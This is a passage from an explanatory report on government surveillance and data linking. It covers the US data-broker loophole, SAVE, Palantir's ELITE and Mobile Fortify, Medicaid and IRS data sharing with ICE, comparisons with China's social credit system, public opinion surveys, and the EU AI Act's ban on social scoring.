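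Another part of the loophole comes from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The law generally stops phone and internet providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give many of those records to private companies. It doesn't stop brokers from then selling the records to the government, and it doesn't cover many apps. Patel could therefore say the FBI's purchases complied with the law without revealing much about what it had bought.

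### Bills to require warrants

Congress could close the loophole without waiting for the courts. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get.

Supporters have since tried to attach the change to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 allows intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one, including their messages with Americans. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. The law doesn't govern purchases from brokers, but it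 expires unless Congress renews it, and the government badly wants it renewed, which gives reformers a chance to bargain for the change.

Two bills introduced in 2026 would renew Section 702 and close the data-broker loophole. The SAFE Act, from Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Richard Durbin, would also require a court order before officials read Americans' messages found in a search of Section 702 data, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and cybersecurity, according to the Washington Times. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, from Lee and Wyden, is broader. A rival proposal, the Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act, would have renewed the powers for three years without a warrant requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (2026).

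House leaders first sought to renew Section 702 for 18 months with no changes. When they seemed to lack the votes, they produced a five-year version with what critics called a "fake warrant" requirement, according to Don Bell in the Project On Government Oversight's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*. On 11 June the House failed to pass even a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 expired that month. Some Democrats had withdrawn their support after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and mortgage official, to temporarily lead the intelligence agencies. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blamed congressional leaders for refusing to allow votes on any reforms.

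Section 702 has expired, but existing court orders allow collection under it to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The expiry did not restrict agencies' purchases of personal data, which never depended on that authority.

In November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits in January. One plan was to put it in the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close. Waiting could help the reformers because Democrats will control both chambers, but Himes and Warner are Democrats too, and the issue has never divided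 neatly along party lines. By early December Congress had not closed the loophole, so federal agencies could keep buying personal data.

### State laws

States have moved faster, although they can't restrict what the FBI buys. In 2025 Montana became the first state to close the loophole for its own government. Its police now generally need a warrant or similar legal process to obtain sensitive electronic data, including location data, even if a company is willing to sell it.

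Other states restrict the sellers, which could also reduce what federal agencies can get. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive personal data, including precise location, since October 2025. Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026. These bans protect people directly, but brokers must work out which records they cover, and the states must catch brokers that ignore them.

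California's Delete Act lets residents use a single website to ask every registered data broker to erase their information, instead of contacting hundreds of companies separately. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. But the law exempts some public records and information covered by other privacy laws, so a broker may delete a person's location data while a background file on them remains.

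## How US agencies link and use the data

The tax service, public health programmes and the Social Security Administration (SSA) often have better records on people than the data the US government gets from brokers, because people must give their real details to get a refund or see a doctor. For about fifty years, American law has mostly kept those agency records apart. Since 2025 the Trump administration has been linking them, largely to find immigrants it can deport and noncitizens on the voter rolls. Courts have stopped some of this work.

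### From separate files to a knock on the door

An agency that joins two files first has to decide which records describe the same person. SAVE, a Homeland Security system that checks citizenship and immigration status, does this by comparing records field by field, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

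Suppose Maria, the nurse with the weather app, was born in Mexico, got her Social Security number as a permanent resident and later became a citizen. Her county uploads its voter list to SAVE, with her name, date of birth and the last four digits of her number. The SSA's system returns true or false for each of these, along with a code for her citizenship. "A" means a US citizen and "B" means a legal immigrant who may work. People don't have to tell the SSA that they have become citizens until they replace their card or claim a benefit, so Maria's code is still B. SAVE has matched her to the correct record, but the citizenship status in that record is out of date.

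If the files also contain Maria's immigration number, SAVE searches other federal systems, which may hold her naturalisation record, and an official reviews the results. Otherwise, the search stops and the county has to ask for more information, which may mean writing to her for proof of citizenship.

Palantir, an American data analysis company, sells software that lets officers search many files at once. Such software typically sorts each agency's records into common categories, such as people, addresses and vehicles, and links related entries. An officer can then open a single profile of a person without knowing that the address came from a hospital claim and the photograph from a visa application.

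In January 2026, *ELITE*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, described a Palantir tool that maps potential deportation targets for ICE. Clicking on a person brings up a dossier and a "confidence score" for their current address. The site then published a version of the tool's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. According to Particle News' summary of this reporting, *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, the score runs from 0 to 100, and officers can select many people at once by drawing a shape on the map.

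The score rates an address, so it is much narrower than the suspicion ratings that police used in Xinjiang. It can still affect where officers go. Suppose a score of 60 meant a 60% chance that the target lived at the address. On a block with 20 such targets, about 12 would probably live there, while an isolated target with a score of 95 would offer one arrest at most. An officer under pressure to make many arrests would choose the block, even though each address is less certain. Officers seem to use the score in roughly this way. In a sworn deposition about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer described using the app to find "target-rich" areas.

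Officers using the software still choose the street, decide whom to stop, judge whether that person is the one in the dossier, and make any arrests. On a crowded block, they will also meet many people who aren't on the map.

### What the Palantir contracts cover

Palantir has supplied ICE with data systems for years. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reports a $30 million contract through 2027 for a platform called ImmigrationOS that would "track immigrants' movements". Procurement records link the name ELITE to a $29.9 million Palantir agreement, which may well be the same contract. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, answered Fortune's questions about how ICE uses ELITE.

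In February 2026 DHS signed a much larger agreement, covering Palantir's commercial software, maintenance and installation "department wide". The contract record in FPDS (2026), the federal procurement database, shows a $1 billion ceiling on orders up to February 2031 and no money committed at signing, though many headlines described the agreement as a billion-dollar award. DHS received one offer. The record doesn't list which databases the software will connect.

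DHS agencies can now order Palantir's products on terms already agreed, without holding a new competition each time, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI* (2026). This makes it easier for border officers, immigration officers and other DHS staff to use the same system. China's social credit system has struggled because it lacks a shared system of this kind. But sharing a supplier doesn't give one agency the legal right to read another's files.

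The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had warned that the administration would make all the government's information searchable through one AI-driven interface. EFF called ELITE the first evidence that its concerns had become reality. ELITE does join health records to immigration enforcement, a large part of what EFF feared, but it is a tool for finding one group of people and is far from giving access to all the government's information.

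### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration officers identify people on the street. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app compares the photo with government images and reports possible matches. It can also take fingerprints without contact and record where the encounter happened, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. CBP, the border agency, runs the technical side of the app for ICE.

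According to an internal DHS privacy document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even when the person is a US citizen or the app finds no match. Someone scanned while walking past an officer can therefore be added to an immigration database for the first time.

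The more faces a search covers, the more likely it is to return a wrong match. An earlier 404 Media article put the collection at 200 million images. At a hypothetical error rate of one false match per billion comparisons, nearly one search in five would return at least one wrong person. The app's developers can require closer matches, but the app would then miss more real ones. Bad light and a moving face make both kinds of error more common.

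A coalition letter from EPIC (2025) complained that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. DHS normally decides through a short initial review whether a system needs this fuller, usually public, assessment. DHS told The Washington Post that the app has "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on how officers use and keep data, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. Both accounts can be true because officials can review an app internally without publishing a full assessment.

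Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. ICE had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and child sexual exploitation cases. Even a tenth of the alleged number would mean that officers use the app routinely.

ICE also plans a version of its facial recognition app for local police it has deputised to enforce immigration law. Its privacy office approved that version for three years under existing paperwork, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. Lawmakers investigating Mobile Fortify want a separate assessment and public notice. DHS had identified 238 uses of AI by 2025, over half of them at ICE and CBP, and listed more than 60 others on an inventory it had not made public, according to a critical report covered in Biometric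 Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

### Why the files were separate

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine federal records, probably using Social Security numbers to identify people. The plan failed after a public outcry. Congress later passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally stops agencies from sharing personal records without consent. The Act has several exceptions, including one for "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which an agency collected the record.

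A 1988 amendment requires agencies to make written agreements before they match records by computer, and Congress specified that it did not authorise a national data bank. A separate law protects tax records more strictly. Most of the recent court cases concern whether these old limits still bind agencies that the president has told to share data.

### Social Security and citizenship

Before 2025, SAVE checked immigrants one at a time and generally couldn't search for citizens born in the United States. In May 2025, DHS and the SSA connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter lists. The agencies were carrying out an order from President Trump to help states find ineligible voters.

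In internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, DHS staff described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that poor citizenship data could cause false results. The agencies published the required notices only after the League of Women Voters and EPIC sued, and made most of the changes effective immediately, before the public could comment.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the overhaul of SAVE broke the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. The Justice Department promised to "aggressively defend" SAVE, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026). An appeals panel voted two to one to leave the ruling in force.

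The Supreme Court then put Sooknanan's order on hold on 25 September, with three justices dissenting. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the majority objected to the order because it prevented even individual checks, which federal law allows shortly before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that the majority had ignored the possible harm to voters. The hold lasts until the appeal and any later request for Supreme Court review are over, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). Until then, the government can use the system even though a court has found it unlawful.

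By September, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. The government considers this useful for finding ineligible voters, but many of the flags could be false positives. If SAVE mislabelled one citizen in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 6,500 people, nearly a quarter of those flagged.

The government had not released SAVE's error rate. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). Other flagged voters may also have been citizens, so a quarter is a minimum for the county, but Travis may not be typical. Trump has ordered agencies to use SAVE and other records to compile lists of adult citizens in every state. Such lists would be much closer to the data centre that Congress rejected than a tool for checking individual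 benefit claims is.

### Health records

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has recent addresses for millions of people. Immigrants without lawful status mostly can't join, but Medicaid can pay for their emergency treatment, so its records can include their addresses. A 2019 rule barred immigration officers from using such data. ICE rescinded the rule, and more than 20 states sued.

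In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the government to share basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, of immigrants without lawful status in those states. He wrote that federal law clearly authorised this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he found the rest of the sharing policy "totally unclear" and that a DHS official called the ruling a victory for "the rule of law and American taxpayers".

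Medicaid officials soon shared more data than the ruling allowed. In January 2026 they sent ICE data on millions of people, including legal immigrants. A separate file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that ICE passed improperly shared data on to Palantir. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, but officials later admitted accidentally sending ICE the file on millions of people again.

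ICE deleted that copy and said nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later it found that half a dozen users still had the January version. An ICE official told the court that the agency couldn't be sure it had found every variation of the file. Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instructions and that its customers control their own data. Deletion orders are hard to enforce when staff can share copies of a file, even if everyone acts in good faith.

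On 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The ruling did not settle whether ICE may have the data of people with temporary permission to stay, including those who came to the country as children. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the scope of his injunction.

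### Tax records

In April 2025, the IRS agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE. ICE requested addresses for 1.28 million people, but the IRS could verify only 47,289, or under 4%. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026), the IRS also admitted mistakenly giving ICE extra address information for fewer than 5% of those it had verified, which would be fewer than 2,400 people.

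The judge in the case found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times, as Farrell (2026) reports in *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*. The law requires an agency to supply the taxpayer's address when it asks for tax information. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, the IRS's procedure required only a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, so a ZIP code was enough. The address requirement is meant to make officers show that they are looking for a particular person, which a ZIP code does very little to show.

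The federal appeals court in Washington seemed at first to favour the government, holding in another case in February 2026 that tax law probably allowed the sharing described in the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The court considered only the agreement's text, not how the IRS had carried it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that district courts in Washington and Massachusetts had meanwhile each blocked the sharing.

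In September the appeals court upheld the Washington block, FedScoop reported. The court found that the IRS's procedure was in "direct violation" of the legal requirements, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group that had brought a similar case. Courts have therefore protected tax records better than other files, probably because the law specifies what a request must contain. The Privacy Act's test of "compatible" purposes gives officials more room to argue.

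### What happens to people

SAVE has caused some of the clearest proven harm. Sooknanan found that some League of Women Voters members lost their voter registrations because SAVE had wrongly identified them as noncitizens. Others had to prove their citizenship again to stay registered. Doing so is quick for some people, but anyone who has lost their papers could miss an election.

Internal documents and sworn testimony show that ICE uses ELITE to choose places to raid. They don't show how many people ICE has arrested or deported as a result, or how many of those people it would have found anyway with older databases, such as the LexisNexis files.

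*The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* (Eddington, 2026) cites NPR reporting that ICE agents had also identified protesters in real time and used a "broad web of surveillance tools" to monitor and even intimidate critics. Eddington works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and campaigns for warrant requirements. If the reporting is right, this is the American practice that most resembles preventive repression, because a masked officer who knows a protester's name and address can frighten them without arresting them.

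Eddington also cites a restricted report by government auditors, obtained by Racket News, which found that the FBI had conducted "assessments" of more than 1,000 news outlets, political office holders and religious organisations. Assessments are inquiries that need no warrant and no evidence of a crime. The number is worrying, but it doesn't show why the FBI opened each assessment. An assessment of a church, for example, could concern a threat against its congregation.

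### When a supplier tries to set a limit

Anthropic, whose rules Chinese officials had broken by using its model Claude for surveillance, has also tried to limit the American government's use of the model. It wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence contracts.

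US agencies believe they may lawfully buy Americans' location data, and a language model could read through it far faster than analysts can. An AI supplier that required only that agencies obey the law would therefore be allowing this surveillance, unless Congress or the courts closed the loophole that lets agencies buy the data from brokers.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

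The Pentagon has a practical point that a commander would not want a supplier to be able to change or restrict a system during an operation. But this reasoning makes it risky for a company to keep the control it would need to enforce any limit on surveillance. Palantir's position that customers control their own data avoids this conflict by leaving decisions about such limits to the government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Whatever the court decides, the case concerns one company's terms, and an agency that dislikes them can look for another supplier. (A later section considers how far companies and courts could restrain a government with more advanced AI.)

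### Does the United States have its own social credit system?

The closest American counterparts to China's blacklists are government penalties for debt and misconduct, though people who compare the two countries usually point to private credit scores.

| Part of China's system | American counterpart | How similar |
|---|---|---|
| Travel limits for people who ignore court judgments | Refusal of passports to parents who owe over $2,500 in child support, and to people with very large tax debts | Fairly similar, but domestic travel is unaffected |
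| Bans on public contracts for blacklisted companies | Federal list of suspended and debarred contractors | Very similar |
| Public naming of offenders | Some states' lists of people with large unpaid taxes | Similar, but less widespread |
| Many agencies punishing the same offence | Separate laws linking particular penalties to particular offences | Only partly similar |
| City points for good and bad acts | No general government scheme | Not similar |

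A typical American credit score runs from 300 to 850 and estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. It is based on records of borrowing and repayment, and doesn't include someone's friends, protests or volunteering. The closest Chinese counterparts are the central bank's loan register and Sesame Credit, which aren't part of the blacklists.

Landlords, many insurers and some employers also use credit reports. Tenant screening companies may add criminal records and eviction cases, sometimes including cases that the tenant won. A family can therefore lose a flat over an old dispute even though no official decided to punish them. This resembles the Chinese idea that one breach should bring restrictions everywhere, but in the United States it happens because many businesses buy the same information, not because the government planned it.

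Americans have more legal rights over these reports than over most data that brokers sell. They can see their reports, dispute mistakes and learn when a report contributed to a refusal. But most negative entries can stay for seven years, and some bankruptcies for ten. The private American system is harsher in this respect than China's, where the most serious credit entries now stay for three years at most.

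The No Fly List also resembles the popular image of social credit because it keeps people off planes even if they haven't been convicted of a crime. It is secret and lists people the US government suspects of links to terrorism, whereas China's defaulter list is public and lists debtors who have ignored a court order. After losing a court case in 2014, the government began telling Americans who had been refused boarding whether they were on the No Fly List, if they asked, but it can still withhold the reasons.

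Checking private files against government lists can also produce false matches. In 2011 a dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after a credit check flagged him as a possible match for a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert on their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could seek damages for its failure to check its data properly. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent their false alerts to any business.

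## What people believe about surveillance

China has never given every citizen a single social credit score, but people who ask whether the United States has its own social credit system usually have such a score in mind. In an October 2018 speech, Vice President Mike Pence described social credit as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Horsley replied later that year, in *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real*, that the system described in most news reports did not exist.

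### Where the citizen score came from

The myth grew out of real things that people misread or confused with one another. One was the State Council's 2014 outline, which used sweeping language but, as *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) points out, contains no scoring method.

The word "credit" added to the confusion. English speakers associate it with loans and credit scores. The Chinese word, *xinyong*, can mean financial credit or trustworthiness in general, and in the official plans it mostly means obeying rules and keeping agreements. According to Horsley, translators often turned the Chinese term for credit reporting into "credit scoring", although the central bank's standard reports contain no score. Companies also have a "universal social credit code", which sounds like a rating but is an identity number.

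Alibaba's Sesame Credit did give users a numerical score, and foreign commentators often presented it as a preview of the government's social credit system. They had some reason to, since in 2015 the central bank allowed eight businesses, including Sesame Credit, to seek licences as credit reporting agencies. In 2018 the bank instead licensed one new agency, Baihang Credit, with all eight as shareholders.

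The intrusive details came from city schemes such as Rongcheng's, where volunteers reported neighbours who quarrelled or left snow on their porches, and those neighbours lost points. A journalist who combined Rongcheng's rules, Sesame Credit's shopping data and the outline's national goals would wrongly describe a single algorithm that monitors 1.4 billion people for behaviour as minor as failing to clear snow. According to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), articles about such a system appeared almost every day, often with face recognition cameras that were not part of the real one.

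Horsley inferred these mix-ups from the errors themselves, without tracing who copied whom, so it is hard to know which mattered most. The myth of a universal score was also believable because Beijing was tightening its control over speech, religion and civil society.

### Corrections that go too far

Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese laws into English, was one of the first to challenge the foreign coverage. Besides the error about the score, Horsley corrected the claim that the system collects data on every citizen. In 2018, adults with no business, loan, credit card, offence or unpaid court judgment were unlikely to be in it. Horsley also corrected the claim that shopping habits, social behaviour and political loyalty affect people's standing, which she blamed on confusion with private programmes like Sesame Credit.

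*China's social credit system is actually quite boring* (Brussee, 2021) added evidence from the cities that were supposed to show the system's future. Many departments in Hefei uploaded no more than a hundred pieces of data a week. Officials in Anqing recorded in great detail how someone had cut through the fence at a pandemic checkpoint and driven over a Communist Party flagpole, causing 20 yuan of damage.

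The corrections are right about the score, but some readers will wrongly conclude from them that the system is harmless. Brussee's article also mentions a city that blacklisted someone over online comments about a Covid outbreak and the threats to parents in Inner Mongolia. Horsley describes a man whose bank refused him a credit card because nobody had told it he was off the blacklist.

Horsley's point about politics has held up less well than the rest. Horsley wrote that punishments relied on published standards of legal compliance in both local and national rules. But at least ten local governments have included punishments for petitioners and protesters in their schemes, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. Meritown's rules on petitioning are an example.

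### What Chinese citizens think of social credit

SCCEI reports that opinion surveys in China have found almost 80% of citizens support social credit. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) surveyed several regions and found the strongest approval among older, wealthier, better-educated and urban residents. Kostka concluded that educated city-dwellers, who might be expected to worry most about privacy, saw social credit as a source of benefits and a way to make people and businesses deal honestly.

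Approval also depends on what people have heard. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this in 2019 by randomly dividing 750 students at three universities in eastern, northern and western China into four groups (*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, 2022). One group got no extra information. Another read about social credit keeping order, for instance by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. A third read about political repression, such as punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, and the last read about both.

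The students' support for social credit averaged 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered it by 12%, or roughly 0.9 points. Reading about order made no difference, presumably because the students had heard that argument many times. Learning about repression had a larger effect on students who relied entirely on state media, probably because it surprised them more. But a fall of 0.9 points would leave average support at about 6.6, so most of the students probably still supported social credit.

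State media had given them little reason to think about repression. The researchers read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state outlets and found that only 2.8%, or about 18, were at all negative. Just one of these had a sentence about possible political repression.

In the researchers' national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more. This doesn't prove that the coverage persuaded them, because people who already trust the government may prefer its media. The student experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what participants read, but students at elite universities aren't typical of the country. In the national survey, 62% also said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them, which suggests that people take scores seriously as a measure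 of character.

### Cameras are popular, and phone monitoring is not

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, asked about surveillance more generally. In March and April 2023, a few months after China dropped most of its pandemic controls, they ran the same online experiment on two separate samples of 1,049 and 1,084 people, mostly young internet users.

All respondents first read that cameras, phones and health codes had helped to catch criminals and control the pandemic. A control group read nothing more. Other groups read that the state was also using these tools to analyse citizens' daily activities, to suppress dissent, or both. The examples came from real cases in state media, including health codes that stopped people from withdrawing their money from banks. Everyone then rated four kinds of monitoring from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

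| Kind of monitoring | Average support | Fall after reading about both uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phones' locations | 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing phone use, including chats, searches and shopping | 2.2 | 12.6% |

The kind of monitoring affected support far more than the information did. Average support was more than a point lower for phone analysis than for street cameras, while reading about both uses never lowered it by more than about a third of a point. Chen and Zhan think people tolerate cameras because the cameras stay in one place and film everybody, whereas people carry their phones everywhere.

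Chen and Zhan found that university graduates and people registered as city residents were less willing than others to accept location tracking. Kostka had found that educated and urban people were the most enthusiastic about social credit. The studies were several years apart and used different samples, but the contrast suggests that Chinese citizens can approve of blacklisting dishonest companies without approving of everything the state does with data. Chen and Zhan measured only opinions, so their results don't show whether people would act on their objections.

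### Can answers given under censorship be trusted?

People in China have good reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger, so some of the approval may come from fear. To allow for this, Chen and Zhan counted how often each person answered "don't know" or "hard to say" to politically sensitive questions, compared with harmless ones such as how old they are. Someone who dodges only the sensitive questions may be hiding an opinion. Adjusting for this barely changed the results. But this method can't detect people who lie, and a frightened person may well feel safer giving a positive answer than a conspicuous "don't know".

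More reassuringly, respondents on average opposed the analysis of phone use, which Chinese police do carry out. If they had answered out of fear, they should have supported that too. But they may feel freer to criticise a technology than to criticise the party, so this is weak evidence that they would answer honestly about China's leaders.

Fear also distorts an experiment less than it distorts a plain approval figure. If everybody adds half a point out of caution, the averages are too high but the difference between the groups stays the same. Reading about repression might make people more cautious, but they would then hide some of their objections, and the real fall in support would be larger than the measured one. (The opposite could happen if readers guessed what the researchers hoped to find and tried to oblige.)

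Learning about repression therefore seems to lower support in China. The approval figure of almost 80% for social credit is less trustworthy, and probably overstates how many people would approve if they were well informed and unafraid.

### What Americans believe

Americans are much more suspicious of their government's surveillance. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked 1,003 adult citizens in June which kinds of information they thought the US government was monitoring. The table gives some of their answers, in percentages.

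| Information about US citizens | Yes, including mine | Yes, but not mine | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public social media posts | 32 | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Faces in public, using face recognition | 32 | 25 | 12 | 31 |
| Location, using GPS data | 27 | 30 | 15 | 29 |
| Financial transactions | 26 | 29 | 16 | 30 |
| Text messages | 26 | 28 | 17 | 29 |
| Medical records | 22 | 22 | 25 | 32 |

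In the same poll, 60% thought surveillance had increased since Donald Trump became president in 2025, and 72% were concerned that the government could use it to target political opponents or suppress dissent. Forty-three percent thought the United States had more government surveillance than other countries, and 17% thought it had less.

These suspicions have hardly changed in a year. In May and June 2025, 29% thought the government was monitoring their location (YouGov, 2025), compared with 27% in 2026, a difference well within the margin of error. Between the two polls, the FBI director testified about buying commercial data, and *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (Joffe-Block, 2026) described agencies buying phone locations in bulk. Neither the testimony nor the report seems to have made many more people think the government was tracking them.

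The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were worried about how the government uses people's data rose from 64% in 2019 to 71% in 2023, according to Tuccille (2023). In a 2026 survey of 1,008 adults by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 74% were worried about the privacy and security of the data the government holds. Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a 'core American value,' expert says* (2026) adds that 73% thought the government was likely to use personal data to "track and monitor anyone they want to".

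### Do Americans underestimate what agencies hold?

People abroad overestimate social credit, but surveys don't show Americans making the opposite mistake of underestimating their own government's surveillance. YouGov asked about 13 kinds of information, and for every kind except medical records, more than half of respondents thought the government was monitoring it and no more than 17% thought it wasn't. Some people probably overestimate the surveillance, since about a quarter believe the government is monitoring their own text messages and there is no public evidence that it reads texts on that scale.

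People most plausibly underestimate government monitoring of medical records. Only 44% thought the government was monitoring anyone's, although it helps run Medicaid and has given ICE data on millions of patients. But "monitoring" is vague, and people who know that an agency holds their hospital bills could still reasonably answer no. Similarly, a phone's location data may be in a commercial database that ICE can search, and people can disagree about whether that counts as monitoring if no officer ever looks at it.

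Many Americans suspect that the government tracks them widely, but they seem to know little about how it gets and uses data. In a 2019 Pew survey, 47% of adults believed that the government was tracking most of their online activity (Route Fifty, *Poll*, 2019), and 78% said they understood very little or nothing about what it did with their data (The Washington Times, 2019).

The clearest factual mistake people make is about companies. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School tested 2,000 Americans on what firms may do with personal data, and 77% failed, according to infoDOCKET (2023). More than eight in ten wrongly believed that the federal health privacy law stops apps from selling users' health data to marketers. People who think such sales are illegal have less reason to suspect that the data could reach a government agency, so they may underestimate the data-broker loophole.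 However, the test had no questions about government.

A pollster could settle this by asking people whether an agency needs a warrant to buy a month of someone's phone locations from a broker. The published results of these surveys include no such question. POGO cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 80% agreed that agencies should get warrants before buying sensitive data, but the question told people that agencies might buy it, so the poll doesn't show whether they already knew.

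Opinions also depend heavily on wording. Verasight's *A slim majority oppose letting the government track location data from online services* (2024) found that only 52% opposed such tracking, while 48% accepted it. People may support requiring a warrant without having a firm view on the practice it would restrict.

### The European ban on social scoring

The mistaken picture of China has influenced European law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of artificial intelligence, including "social scoring". In the 2021 draft, that term meant AI systems that scored people's "trustworthiness" for public authorities. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft banned these systems if the scores led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

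The EU AI Act bans social scoring. A government that scores its citizens' trustworthiness is almost exactly what foreigners imagined China's social credit system to be. The Act doesn't mention China, but Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* calls the ban "explicitly inspired by China". It also describes social credit as a plan to rate every Chinese citizen's behaviour using AI, so the misconception appears even in scholarship about the ban.

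While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Brussee said it was "essentially banning thin air", according to MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong*. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* noted that some critics thought the ban might target something that did not exist, while others thought it did not go far enough.

In February 2023, members of the European Parliament extended the ban to private companies, according to European Business Review's *AI Act* (2023). The final text no longer mentions trustworthiness. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to worse treatment that occurs in a context unrelated to the data, is unjustified, or is out of proportion to what the person did.

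The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a bank can still use AI to score borrowers on relevant financial data, although it must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A welfare office that used AI to rate claimants by who their friends are and cut their benefits would probably break the law. Many real cases will be harder to judge. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a separate assessment of each case, and the European Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

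The ban applies only to AI systems, so it would not cover much of what China does, such as a court listing debtors in an ordinary database or a village scorekeeper using a calculator. As long as they didn't use AI, officials could punish one offence with restrictions in many unrelated areas of life without breaking this part of the Act, though other European laws might stop them.

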